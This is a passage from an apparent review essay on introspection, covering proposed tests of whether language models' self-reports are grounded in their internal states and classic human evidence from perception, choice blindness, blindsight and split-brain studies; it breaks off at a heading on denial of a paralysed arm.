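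Grounding is hard to establish because whatever changes the state may also change the report by another path. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Suppose developers train a model on examples of risky choices, and it later describes itself as a risk-taker. The description may be based on the new preference, or the training may have taught the model the two separately. A researcher could test this by changing only the preference and checking whether the description changes too.

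### The temperature experiment

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) consider Comșa and Shanahan's definition too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, and a causal process links the fever to her report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

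One definition of introspection is a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. This requires privileged access but not perfect reliability. If a model is right about some internal state 80% of the time, and the best outsider using no more computation is right 60% of the time, the model meets the definition. It would still do so if an outsider could reach 95% with a hundred times the computation.

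To show that the difference matters, Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with four newer models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), then say whether its temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some for neither. They ran every prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2.

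The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also answered "high" more often after writing about a fictional creature than after writing about an elephant. Their answers were evidently based on how creative the sentence was.

In a second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences generated at the lowest and highest temperatures and showed them, with a description of the original request, to all four models. If a model has privileged access to its temperature, its own report should be more accurate than another model's judgement of the same sentence. The self-reports were no more accurate than the outside judgements, and neither were more accurate than chance.

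These results undermine the temperature example more than they support the stricter definition. A model whose answers are no better than chance has not shown even the lighter kind of introspection. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the self-reporting models ran at the temperature being judged while the outside judges all ran at zero. Temperature is also an unpromising target for introspection, because the software applies it only after the network has computed its scores, so the network's activations need not represent the current setting.

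The thermometer example supports the definition better: if an outsider can learn as much from the same evidence with the same effort, asking the model adds nothing. But the definition is about reliability, and a reliable report can be ungrounded. Suppose developers secretly give a model an unusual preference and separately train it to describe that preference. The model can then describe the preference more accurately and with less effort than an outsider could, so it arguably meets the definition. Yet its description is ungrounded, because it would stay the same if someone later removed the preference.

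### Looking for a second-order process

Singh and colleagues accept that introspection requires privileged access but deny that this is enough. Their first condition is that the model's text input must not give away the answer to a question about the model's activations. Let *t* be the text, *h(t)* the activations it produces, and *y(t)* the correct answer. The mutual information *I(A; B)* measures, in bits, how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Singh and colleagues require *I(t; y(t))* to be small, so that the text reveals little about the answer, and *I(h(t); y(t))* to be large, so that the activations reveal a lot.

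No unmodified model can literally satisfy this condition. If a fixed model computes *h(t)* from the text *t*, and *y(t)* depends only on *h(t)*, then the text completely determines the answer, and the two quantities are equal. For such a model, the condition makes sense only if "information" means what an outsider could extract without the model's weights, which brings it close to the limit Song and colleagues place on computation. The condition can hold literally if a researcher alters the activations directly, because the text then no longer determines them.

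Singh and colleagues applied the condition to earlier experiments in which a model sees example sentences with labels derived from its own activations, then predicts the label of a new sentence. In one version, a simple classifier that saw only the initial encodings of the words did about as well as the model, so success did not require privileged access. In another, they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. This suggests that the model had been relying on meaning, although it might have been unable to learn such an arbitrary category from examples even with some access to its activations.

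Their second condition is that the report must come from a *second-order* process, one whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. A model that labels a film review as positive reads the label off its activations, which nobody calls introspection, and they argue that answering a question about its own activations may be no different. If first-order and second-order processes are separate, either should be able to fail without the other. A first-order failure gives a wrong answer, while a second-order failure can leave the answer right but the confidence in it misplaced.

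One proposed minimum criterion is that a model can tell a change to its activations from a change to its prompt, which the open models tested could not do reliably. Its proponents hold that no behavioural test, including this one, can establish a second-order process. They would require evidence from inside the model, such as an intervention that disrupts its reports about its decisions but not the decisions.

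The definitions disagree about particular reports:

| Report | Causal link (Comșa and Shanahan) | Lindsey's four criteria | Advantage over a third party (Song) | Singh's two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I read the poem aloud" | Fails | Fails accuracy | Fails | Fails both |
| "My temperature is low", correctly inferred from the model's own text | Passes | Fails internality | Fails | Fails both |
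| "I am thinking about love", from a planted tendency to say the word | Passes | Fails metacognitive representation | Passes, if outsiders see only the prompt | Passes privileged access, fails second-order process |

### Computation shared by a decision and its report

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) proposes a test that also examines the model's internal computation. If the same computation contributes to both a decision and the model's account of it, that counts as evidence that the account is grounded.

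Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character gave weights to five attributes, such as noise and price, and preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The training showed the model which option each character would choose, but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights and compared its answers with the weights its choices implied.

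The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices implied. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to describe its preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, starting one of each pair from the early version and the other from the late version. They trained both on the same new character, using a small set of added weights. Both chose well, but only the one from the late version described its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to its decisions and to its reports, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. The average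 similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

The method does not require anyone to understand the report, so it could in principle apply to claims that nobody can check. So far it distinguishes accurate models from inaccurate ones only as groups, because scores varied widely among the accurate models and overlapped with those of the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues therefore say a low score is not strong evidence against a report. They suggest an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer by an ungrounded route.

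Shared computation is also not enough for what Singh and colleagues want. A model could store the fact that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise, use it to choose a washing machine, and use it to answer a question about him. Its decision and report would then share a cause, even if the model never represented its own decision.

### Whether introspection needs a subject

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that language models cannot introspect even if their reports depend on their internal states, because introspection gives *self*-knowledge and they have no suitable self. The argument has three parts, and Zakharova considers each sufficient on its own.

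One argument is that introspection takes time, so it needs a subject that persists while it happens. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's account, a person persists through psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, if they have the right kind of cause. Zakharova holds that a chatbot lacks these connections, because each step of a conversation is a separate computation, perhaps in a different data centre, and only a written record joins the steps. This description omits that a model's layers also use vectors from earlier positions in the text, though it is debatable whether that is the right kind of connection. Zakharova also acknowledges that a subject that existed for only a single pass through the network might conceivably introspect.

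Introspection seems to exclude one kind of mistake. A person can be wrong about whether she is hungry. But as the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed, if she has her usual access to her hunger, she cannot sensibly think that someone is hungry and wonder whether it is her. Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. A model that infers its temperature from a passage lacks this immunity, because another model could have written the passage.

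That objection is strong against the temperature example, which also fails Lindsey's internality criterion and Song and colleagues' definition. It is much weaker against a report that depends directly on activations. If only the system's own activations can influence the report, it could not be describing another system's state by mistake.

The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define a system as introspecting if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Zakharova objects that if introspection is just monitoring oneself and adjusting one's behaviour, it is everywhere, including in systems that clearly don't introspect.

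Defenders of a functional notion can reply that it needs neither a lasting subject nor immunity to misidentification, because it concerns what a report depends on and how the system can use the information. A fuel gauge has no self, but drivers are right to rely on it because its reading depends on the fuel in the tank. The gauge also illustrates Zakharova's point, since nobody would say that it introspects. The objections therefore bear on whether a model's reports amount to self-knowledge in the traditional sense, but they give little reason to doubt that a report could be good evidence about the state it describes.

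### How much a single report can show

A system with access to some information may not report it because nobody asked, because its response criterion is high, or because its training rewarded a different answer. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that access is missing. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not have access to some state. If it does, it will report the state in 20% of trials, and if it doesn't, it never will. After one trial without a report, Bayes' rule gives the probability of access as

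0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44.

The silence has lowered the probability only from 50% to 44%. Ten silent trials would lower it to about 10% if they were independent, but they often aren't, because a model that has learned to deny having internal states may deny them all ten times.

An accurate report is weak evidence of access if the system could have given the same answer without it. Suppose a model with access would answer correctly 90% of the time, and a model without access could infer the right answer 80% of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability of access from 50% to just 53%.

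A correct self-report is much stronger evidence of access if the experimenter chooses a state that is hard to guess. If a model without access would name the state correctly only 2% of the time, one correct answer raises the probability of access from 50% to 91%, even if a model with access would succeed in only 20% of trials. This calculation assumes that nothing in the prompt or the model's earlier output reveals the answer.

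## Behavioural experiments on what people know and what they say

Experimenters who study healthy people can rarely set or observe the internal state that a report describes, so they compare what people say with something else they do. In some experiments, people used information they had failed to report. In others, people explained a choice with reasons that cannot have been the real ones.

### Letters that fade before people can name them

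People who glimpse a card of letters often insist that they saw more than they can name. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, tested whether they are right. He showed five people cards of letters, or of letters and numbers, for a twentieth of a second and asked them to write down everything they contained. They averaged about 4.3 correct symbols whether the card held six, eight or twelve. Leaving a card in view for half a second made no systematic difference.

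Sperling then borrowed an idea from school examinations, which sample what a student knows instead of asking for all of it. His fullest cards had three rows of four symbols. As soon as the card disappeared, a high, middle or low tone told the person which row to write down. She could not know in advance which row that would be, so her score on it was a fair sample of what she had available from the whole card. On average, people got about 3.03 of the four symbols right. Multiplying by the number of rows gives

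3.03 × 3 = 9.1 symbols available,

which is more than twice what people could write down when they had to report everything. If they had only ever had 4.3 symbols, spread evenly over the card, they would have averaged 1.4 per row.

The surplus faded within a second. When the tone came one second after the card disappeared, people got 38% of the row right, which implies that 0.38 × 12 = 4.6 symbols were available, hardly more than in a full report. Some people had also begun to guess which row the tone would indicate when they expected it to come late. Sperling therefore told them to wait for the tone before reading anything, and he used cards with more symbols, which made guessing the row less rewarding.

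Philosophers disagree about what the surplus shows. Block takes Sperling's result as evidence that experience "overflows" access. *Symposium on Gross and Flombaum* quotes his claim that people are "conscious of more than we can report or think about". On this reading, people experience nearly all the letters in detail, and the tone determines which few they name.

According to *No watershed* (Phillips, 2015), Sperling himself thought that the tone lets people transfer selected letters from a rich, fast-fading image to a smaller but more durable memory. That mechanism would work the same way whether or not the image was conscious. Sid Kouider and his colleagues propose that before the tone, people are conscious of only a few specific details and generic information, such as the presence of letters. Block counters that if this were so, people should make many mistakes about the items nobody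 asked them to report, whereas Kouider's group found few. *The Overflow Cup Runneth Over* replies that Kouider's view allows people to see some specific letters before the tone, so it need not predict many mistakes.

Block's argument does not require any of the letters to be inaccessible. *Sid Kouider on Partial Awareness* recounts his distinction between experience that a person could never access and experience that she merely cannot access all at once. Sperling's participants could access any row, but not all three at once, and this is true whichever side is right about experience. Settling that dispute would require separating the brain's basis for experience from the machinery behind reports of it, the problem Block poses in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*.

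### Objects that people deny noticing

Sperling's participants knew that they had missed something, but in inattentional blindness, people busy with one task deny seeing an unexpected object in plain view. About half of people who count passes in a basketball video fail to report a woman in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Many researchers have concluded that these people are not aware of the object at all, and some, including global workspace theorists, have used this as evidence that awareness requires attention.

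In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) checked this conclusion with five online experiments on more than 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the edge of the display. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told these 107 that there had been a line and asked which side it was on, and 63.6% answered correctly, against 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, the researchers asked 234 people who had denied noticing anything whether the line was red or blue, and 58.5% answered correctly.

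Each person could take the test only once, because asking the question reveals the surprise. Nartker and colleagues pooled everyone's answers and analysed them as if they came from one person. A group could score 63.6% because 27% of its members knew the side and the others guessed, or because every member had a faint impression. The researchers favour the second explanation, that inattention weakens awareness without abolishing it.

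The researchers also considered whether the result came only from people who were unsure about their "no". In an experiment with 5,296 people, the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still located the line better than chance, with a sensitivity equivalent to about 60% correct. But the 601 who were fairly confident scored the equivalent of 51%, which was not significantly better than guessing. This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that awareness falls smoothly as people become surer that they saw nothing.

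To measure people's response criterion, the researchers also asked people who were shown no extra object whether they had noticed anything. In the largest experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the sides of a box. For most of them, an orange or green shape also crossed the display for five seconds. Of the 8,069 people shown the shape, 71.0% said they had noticed something, as did 7.2% of those not shown it. These rates imply a *d′* of 2.01 and a cautious criterion. With the same *d′* and a criterion midway between the two curves, about 16% of people would miss the shape instead of 29%, and false alarms would rise to 16%. On this model, caution accounts for a little under half of the apparent blindness.

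People may hesitate to answer "yes" because they doubt that what they saw counts as unusual, worry that they could not describe it, or fear that it would suggest they had neglected the counting.

The 2,339 people who denied noticing the shape could tell its colour and form slightly better than chance, but not which side it was on. Their sensitivity would give about 52% correct answers for colour and 55% for form in someone who favoured neither answer, so their caution about reporting the shape does not mean they saw it well. Only a very large experiment could have detected such small effects.

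Nartker and colleagues treat a deliberate answer about what something looked like as evidence of conscious perception unless they have good reason to think otherwise. They acknowledge that the answers could instead draw on unconscious information, as in the usual interpretation of blindsight. In either case, a person's report of having noticed nothing is a poor measure of how much information they have.

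### Reasons that people give for their choices

The best-known evidence that people also say more than they know comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 account gives the shares, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position when asked why they had chosen a pair, and nearly everyone said no when asked whether it could have mattered.

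Many of the people who denied that position influenced them could have been right about themselves. If position had no effect, the two pairs on the right would have received about 26 of the 52 choices. They received 37, so position may have changed as few as 11 people's choices. The experiment cannot identify which of the denials were wrong.

A study of word associations has the same limitation. Students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then were asked to name things such as a detergent. Learning the relevant pairs raised the frequency of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers with reasons such as "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could recall most of the pairs. The limitation is that about half of those who gave a target answer would have given it without learning the pairs.

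In an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported using the hint, even after persistent questioning. Before swinging the cord, Maier also showed some people a hint he had found to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

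Nisbett and Wilson believed that people make such errors because they merely judge which causes are plausible. If so, observers should make the same errors. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant. Different versions included or left out facts such as that she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had not read the file predicted how such facts would affect someone's ratings. The table gives the correlations.

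| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Most people know that good grades make someone seem intelligent, so agreement on this rating is weak evidence of where the readers' reports came from. Agreement on the other ratings is more informative, because readers and observers made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a self-report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's account. Song and colleagues later gave language models much the same test.

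The study has weaknesses. Each correlation covers only five facts. Each woman read only one version of the file, so the experiment measured the average effect of the spilled coffee across readers, while each woman reported its effect on herself. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the readers did have some access to their own mental processes.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other problems. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted the actual influences no better than their participants did. They said that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies could not show that people are never accurate, only that any access people have is not enough to make their later explanations reliable.

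*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might know by introspection that the last pair seemed softer to her. To establish that its position *made* it seem softer, she would have to compare many choices in different orders. This defence therefore concedes that she may not know what caused her impression.

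### Explanations for choices that people did not make

Stocking experiments cannot show that any particular person's explanation is false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues solved this problem with a card trick. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. The experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and asked her why she had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a hidden card to give her the photograph she had rejected.

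Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. This excludes two of the 120 participants, who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. Even with unlimited time to choose and a pair of dissimilar faces, people noticed at once on no more than 27% of trials. The researchers later told participants about the switches and asked those who said they had noticed something to pick out the photographs involved. Counting every possible detection, including those from people who also picked out unchanged photographs, raised the overall rate to at most 26%. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*. Of the people who missed every switch, 84% believed that they would notice one.

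Some participants justified their choice with features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. These explanations must be confabulations, since those features could not have attracted them to the woman they chose. Other explanations still fitted the original choice. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said she had chosen her for her smile. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", were too general to classify because they could apply to either woman. Raters who did not know which trials involved a switch found the explanations on those trials just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest.

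People's explanations for switched photographs resemble their ordinary explanations, and on what Johansson and colleagues call a radical reading, this casts doubt on the ordinary ones too. The similarity alone cannot show that the ordinary explanations were confabulated, because grounded and confabulated reports can sound alike. The experimenter had also given people false evidence about what they had chosen. When the photographs are not switched, people's real reasons apply to the face in front of them.

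The detection rates also depend on how the researchers measured them. They relied on spontaneous comments and later interviews to imitate everyday choices. They expected a forced-choice question after each trial would have revealed more detections, and that most people told to look for switches would have spotted them immediately.

The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched jams and teas after people had chosen between them. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *People confabulate with high confidence*, researchers have since extended the finding to economic, political and moral choices, but other experiments suggest that people have reasonable access to what drives their decisions.

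### When verbal reports are accurate

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon described when to trust what people say about their thinking. People can report the information they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 36 by 24 may say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two". Speaking may slow her down but should not change how she does the sum. A report given right after a short task can also be accurate, because some of the steps are still in memory.

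Reports become less reliable when the experimenter waits too long to ask or asks for a general account of many trials. Asking *why* is also risky, because the answer may depend on something the person never attended to, and she may infer an answer instead of remembering one. On this account, the shopper attended to the stockings but not to the effect of their order, so she had no memory of that effect.

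The account is useful only if the experimenter has independent evidence of what a person attended to, such as the order in which she looked at things. Otherwise anyone could explain away a false report by saying that the person wasn't attending to the right information.

Recent experiments have tested people in conditions that favour accurate self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

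The researchers compared these ratings with weights that they inferred from the choices. In the standard model, a person gives each home the value

*V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉*,

where *x* is how well the home does on an attribute and *w* is how much that attribute matters to her. Suppose she gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.675 + 0.04 = 0.715 to her. One that scores 0.5 and 0.9 is worth 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555, so she should choose the larger home. With enough choices, a researcher can work backwards to the weights. If she then says that kitchens mattered most, her choices contradict her.

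Earlier researchers often assumed that everyone chooses according to the standard model. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single attribute, and found that only 40% of people used the standard model.

The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, in which people had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. About half the people in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about which combination of shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

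The results for weights surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three of them predicted one as high as 0.80.

These people showed awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because they described their own weights more accurately than observers did. Each observer in a new group saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights more accurately. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for people describing themselves. These observers had much better evidence than those in the job-applicant study, who had only a brief description of each fact.

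The two sets of findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues listed the possible influences in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, while Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would not think of. This suggests that people can often say how much they cared about something they deliberately considered, but are much worse at detecting influences they did not consider. Accuracy also varied widely between people, from near perfect to worse than chance, and self-insight questionnaires did not predict who would be accurate.

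### What another response cannot reveal

In all these experiments, researchers infer a person's inner state from another response, and asking for that response can change the state. Sperling's tone directed people to one row while their memory of the letters was still fading. Telling people that there was a red line may likewise make them search their memory for it. An accurate answer shows that they could use the information after the question, but not whether they had access to it before.

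Choice blindness raises a similar problem. Johansson and colleagues mention finding that switched trials can change people's preferences. A participant who praises the dark hair of a woman they rejected may therefore be describing a preference they have just formed. Their explanation would be false about their original choice, even if it accurately described how they now felt.

People's advantage over observers may also come from general knowledge of their own preferences. Someone who has always hated small homes could report a high weight on size because she knows this about herself, without consulting the process behind her latest choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers were no better at describing people demographically similar to them.

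They suggest a stronger test, in which a subtle visual cue changes how people weigh the attributes in a way nobody would expect. People who could report the change would probably not be relying on general knowledge about themselves. But the experimenter would still have to infer the new weights from their choices, and a poor model of how they chose could make an accurate report look wrong.

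## Brain-damaged and unresponsive patients

Brain injury or surgery can leave information intact but cut it off from speech. Researchers who know where the damage is can present a stimulus to the disconnected part of the brain and ask for a response that doesn't depend on speech. When a patient cannot respond at all, researchers can sometimes use a recording of brain activity instead.

### Accurate guesses about unseen objects

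Most visual information reaches the rest of the cortex through the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Each side of this area receives information from the opposite side of wherever a person is looking, so people with severe damage to one side say they are blind in the opposite half of the scene. Smaller pathways from the eyes bypass this area, which may be how blindsight patients such as D.B. can still locate things in their blind half.

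G.Y., an especially closely studied patient, lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at the age of eight. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, quotes G.Y. as recalling that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts". When Stoerig and Barth asked him to press a button whenever he saw a bright white spot, he missed nearly every spot on his right, except near the centre of his vision, where some cortex had survived. In forced-choice tests, however, he could distinguish emotional expressions and directions of movement on that side, and in some conditions he was right about movement almost every time.

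Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, emphasise an experiment in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues showed him weaker stimuli on his sighted side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side.

### Whether blindsight patients are only cautious

Phillips argues that these patients see consciously, but so poorly and strangely that they hesitate to call it seeing. On this view, blindsight is an extreme case of a high response criterion. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that when G.Y. answered yes or no, his criterion was about two standard deviations above the midpoint between the "stimulus" and "no stimulus" curves. When he chose which of two intervals contained the stimulus, he showed almost no bias. With a *d′* of 2 and a criterion that high, a person would say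 "yes" to only 16% of the stimuli but pick the correct interval 92% of the time.

The wording of the question also matters. When Stoerig and Barth told G.Y. to press the button if he was "aware" of something, rather than if he "saw" something, he responded to the same spots across large parts of his blind side. Phillips thinks the new wording lowered G.Y.'s criterion. In another experiment, researchers told G.Y. where a black circle would flash. At two of the locations, he chose the correct interval at least 97% of the time and reported awareness on more than 60% of trials, remarking that he was "seeing a lot".

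Phillips does not think equal accuracy on both sides implies equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lamp, while someone who cannot recognise shapes can use its colour. They may be equally accurate even though they see different things. G.Y. could likewise get the right answer from an odd impression he would not describe as seeing.

Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast, high-contrast movement. Their case rests on faint, static stimuli, where they think caution does not adequately explain why patients deny seeing anything. G.Y. was as willing to bet money on his answers for the blind side as for the sighted side, so he was not generally cautious about the blind side. But his high bets were a less reliable sign that his answers were right on the blind side than on the sighted side. Phillips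 replies that the best strategy was to bet on every answer, whether or not he was aware of anything, so the bets are weak evidence about awareness.

Michel and Lau also object that a vague feeling that something appeared cannot explain how a patient knows *which* thing appeared. They cite Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi's *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (2016), in which a patient, S.L., had to discriminate features such as colour and orientation. She reported some awareness on more than half the trials, yet performed at chance on four of the five tasks. Her reports of awareness evidently did not depend on the features she was asked to distinguish.

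The disagreement is partly about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a decision about how to answer. Michel and Lau propose that there is also a *perceptual criterion*, the strength that activity in the visual system must reach before a person perceives anything, however they decide to answer. Such a threshold would explain why people do not constantly see faint objects, even though the neurons that respond to those objects sometimes fire spontaneously. Researchers have made mice more or less ready to respond to a stimulus by altering neurons in the primary visual cortex, with little effect on sensitivity. The alterations came unpredictably from trial to trial, probably too quickly for the mice to have changed their strategy. If damage has left G.Y. with a very high perceptual criterion, he says "no" because he perceives nothing, and his caution results from his blindness.

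Azzopardi and Cowey also compared his sensitivity (*d′*) in the two kinds of task, the standard way to check whether caution alone explains a denial. For moving stimuli, his yes-or-no answers and forced choices implied the same *d′*, so a high criterion is enough to explain his denials. For static stimuli, his forced choices implied a clearly higher *d′* than his yes-or-no answers did. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same gap in two monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side, but not when they viewed barely visible stimuli on their healthy side.

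A drifting criterion could produce this gap. If the true *d′* is 2 and the criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, the yes-or-no answers imply a *d′* of only 2/√2 = 1.41, while the forced choices are unaffected. Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested this explanation. Phillips considers it compatible with poor conscious vision. Michel and Lau ask why G.Y.'s criterion would drift for static stimuli and not for moving ones, and suggest that he does not experience the static ones and so has nothing to base a stable criterion on.

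For moving stimuli, Phillips has the stronger argument. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* supports him by reporting no sign of blindsight in another patient, S.T., because his accuracy about motion on his blind side rose and fell with his awareness of it. For static stimuli, the gap in sensitivity and the 3% figure make it harder to believe that G.Y. could have reported all the information he used, though they don't rule it out.

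One patient is enough to show that accurate choices and denials of sight can occur together, but identifying which damage is responsible is much harder from a single case. Metal clips in D.B.'s brain have prevented researchers from mapping his lesion carefully. Small islands of surviving cortex might explain some patients' abilities. G.Y. also has a small lesion elsewhere in his brain, and his visual pathways have reorganised since childhood.

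### What the speaking hemisphere does not know

Split-brain patients such as P.S. have a more clearly defined disconnection, because surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. The operation has little visible effect on everyday life. According to *A little history goes a long way*, this puzzled Roger Sperry, who cut the same fibres in cats and monkeys, which also seemed normal until he designed tests that sent information to only one hemisphere.

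An experimenter can show a picture to only one hemisphere of a split-brain patient by flashing it to one side of the point where the patient is looking. A picture on the left goes to the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but in most people cannot speak. This explains the classic result described in *Visual integration across fixation*, in which the patient says he saw nothing, but his left hand correctly identifies the object, for example by drawing it.

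Gazzaniga and LeDoux extended this test to the patient P.S., who had explained that he stood up to stretch. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to choose related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, which could be used to clear the snow. When they asked why he chose them, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

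The first part of P.S.'s explanation was true. His left hemisphere had seen the claw, so what he said about the chicken may have been based on that. It had not seen the snow, but it could see his left hand on the shovel, and according to Gazzaniga's interpreter theory, it made up a reason for that choice. P.S. apparently gave both parts of the answer in the same matter-of-fact way.

Gazzaniga's explanation depends on the left hemisphere having lacked the information, and later work has shown that researchers cannot assume this of every patient. Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two split-brain patients in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). Both could report whether an object had appeared anywhere in view, and they did well above chance on its location, orientation and identity. It made little difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right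 hand or in words. But they could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had split each patient's perception but not their consciousness.

Gazzaniga and other researchers replied that the hemispheres might be exchanging cues outside the brain, a process they call *cross-cueing*. If the right hemisphere sees something and moves the eyes or tenses a muscle, the left hemisphere can sense the movement and infer what the right one saw. Such a cue could easily indicate one of two or three possible answers, but it would convey an unfamiliar picture poorly. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, and deeper connections that the surgeons left intact may carry simple visual information.

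These replies explain how a patient might name something on the left without having an undivided consciousness. They also weaken the classic test, because correct speech does not prove that information crossed between the hemispheres inside the brain. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, describes a remaining paradox: laboratory tests suggest two streams of consciousness, while patients and the people close to them notice only one person.

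One of Pinto's patients, D.D.C., later took part in two experiments. *Visual integration across fixation* found that he was very poor at matching two pictures on opposite sides of his visual field but felt very confident that he was doing well. When the task forced him to work through the pictures deliberately, one after another, he could combine them. The paper proposes that the operation cut a fast, automatic route between the two halves of vision but left a slow, deliberate one. The extra time would presumably also help cross-cueing, so the result does not settle the dispute. D.D.C.'s confidence is easier to interpret, because he had lost an ability and his judgement of his own performance did not reflect the loss.

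### Denying a paralysed arm

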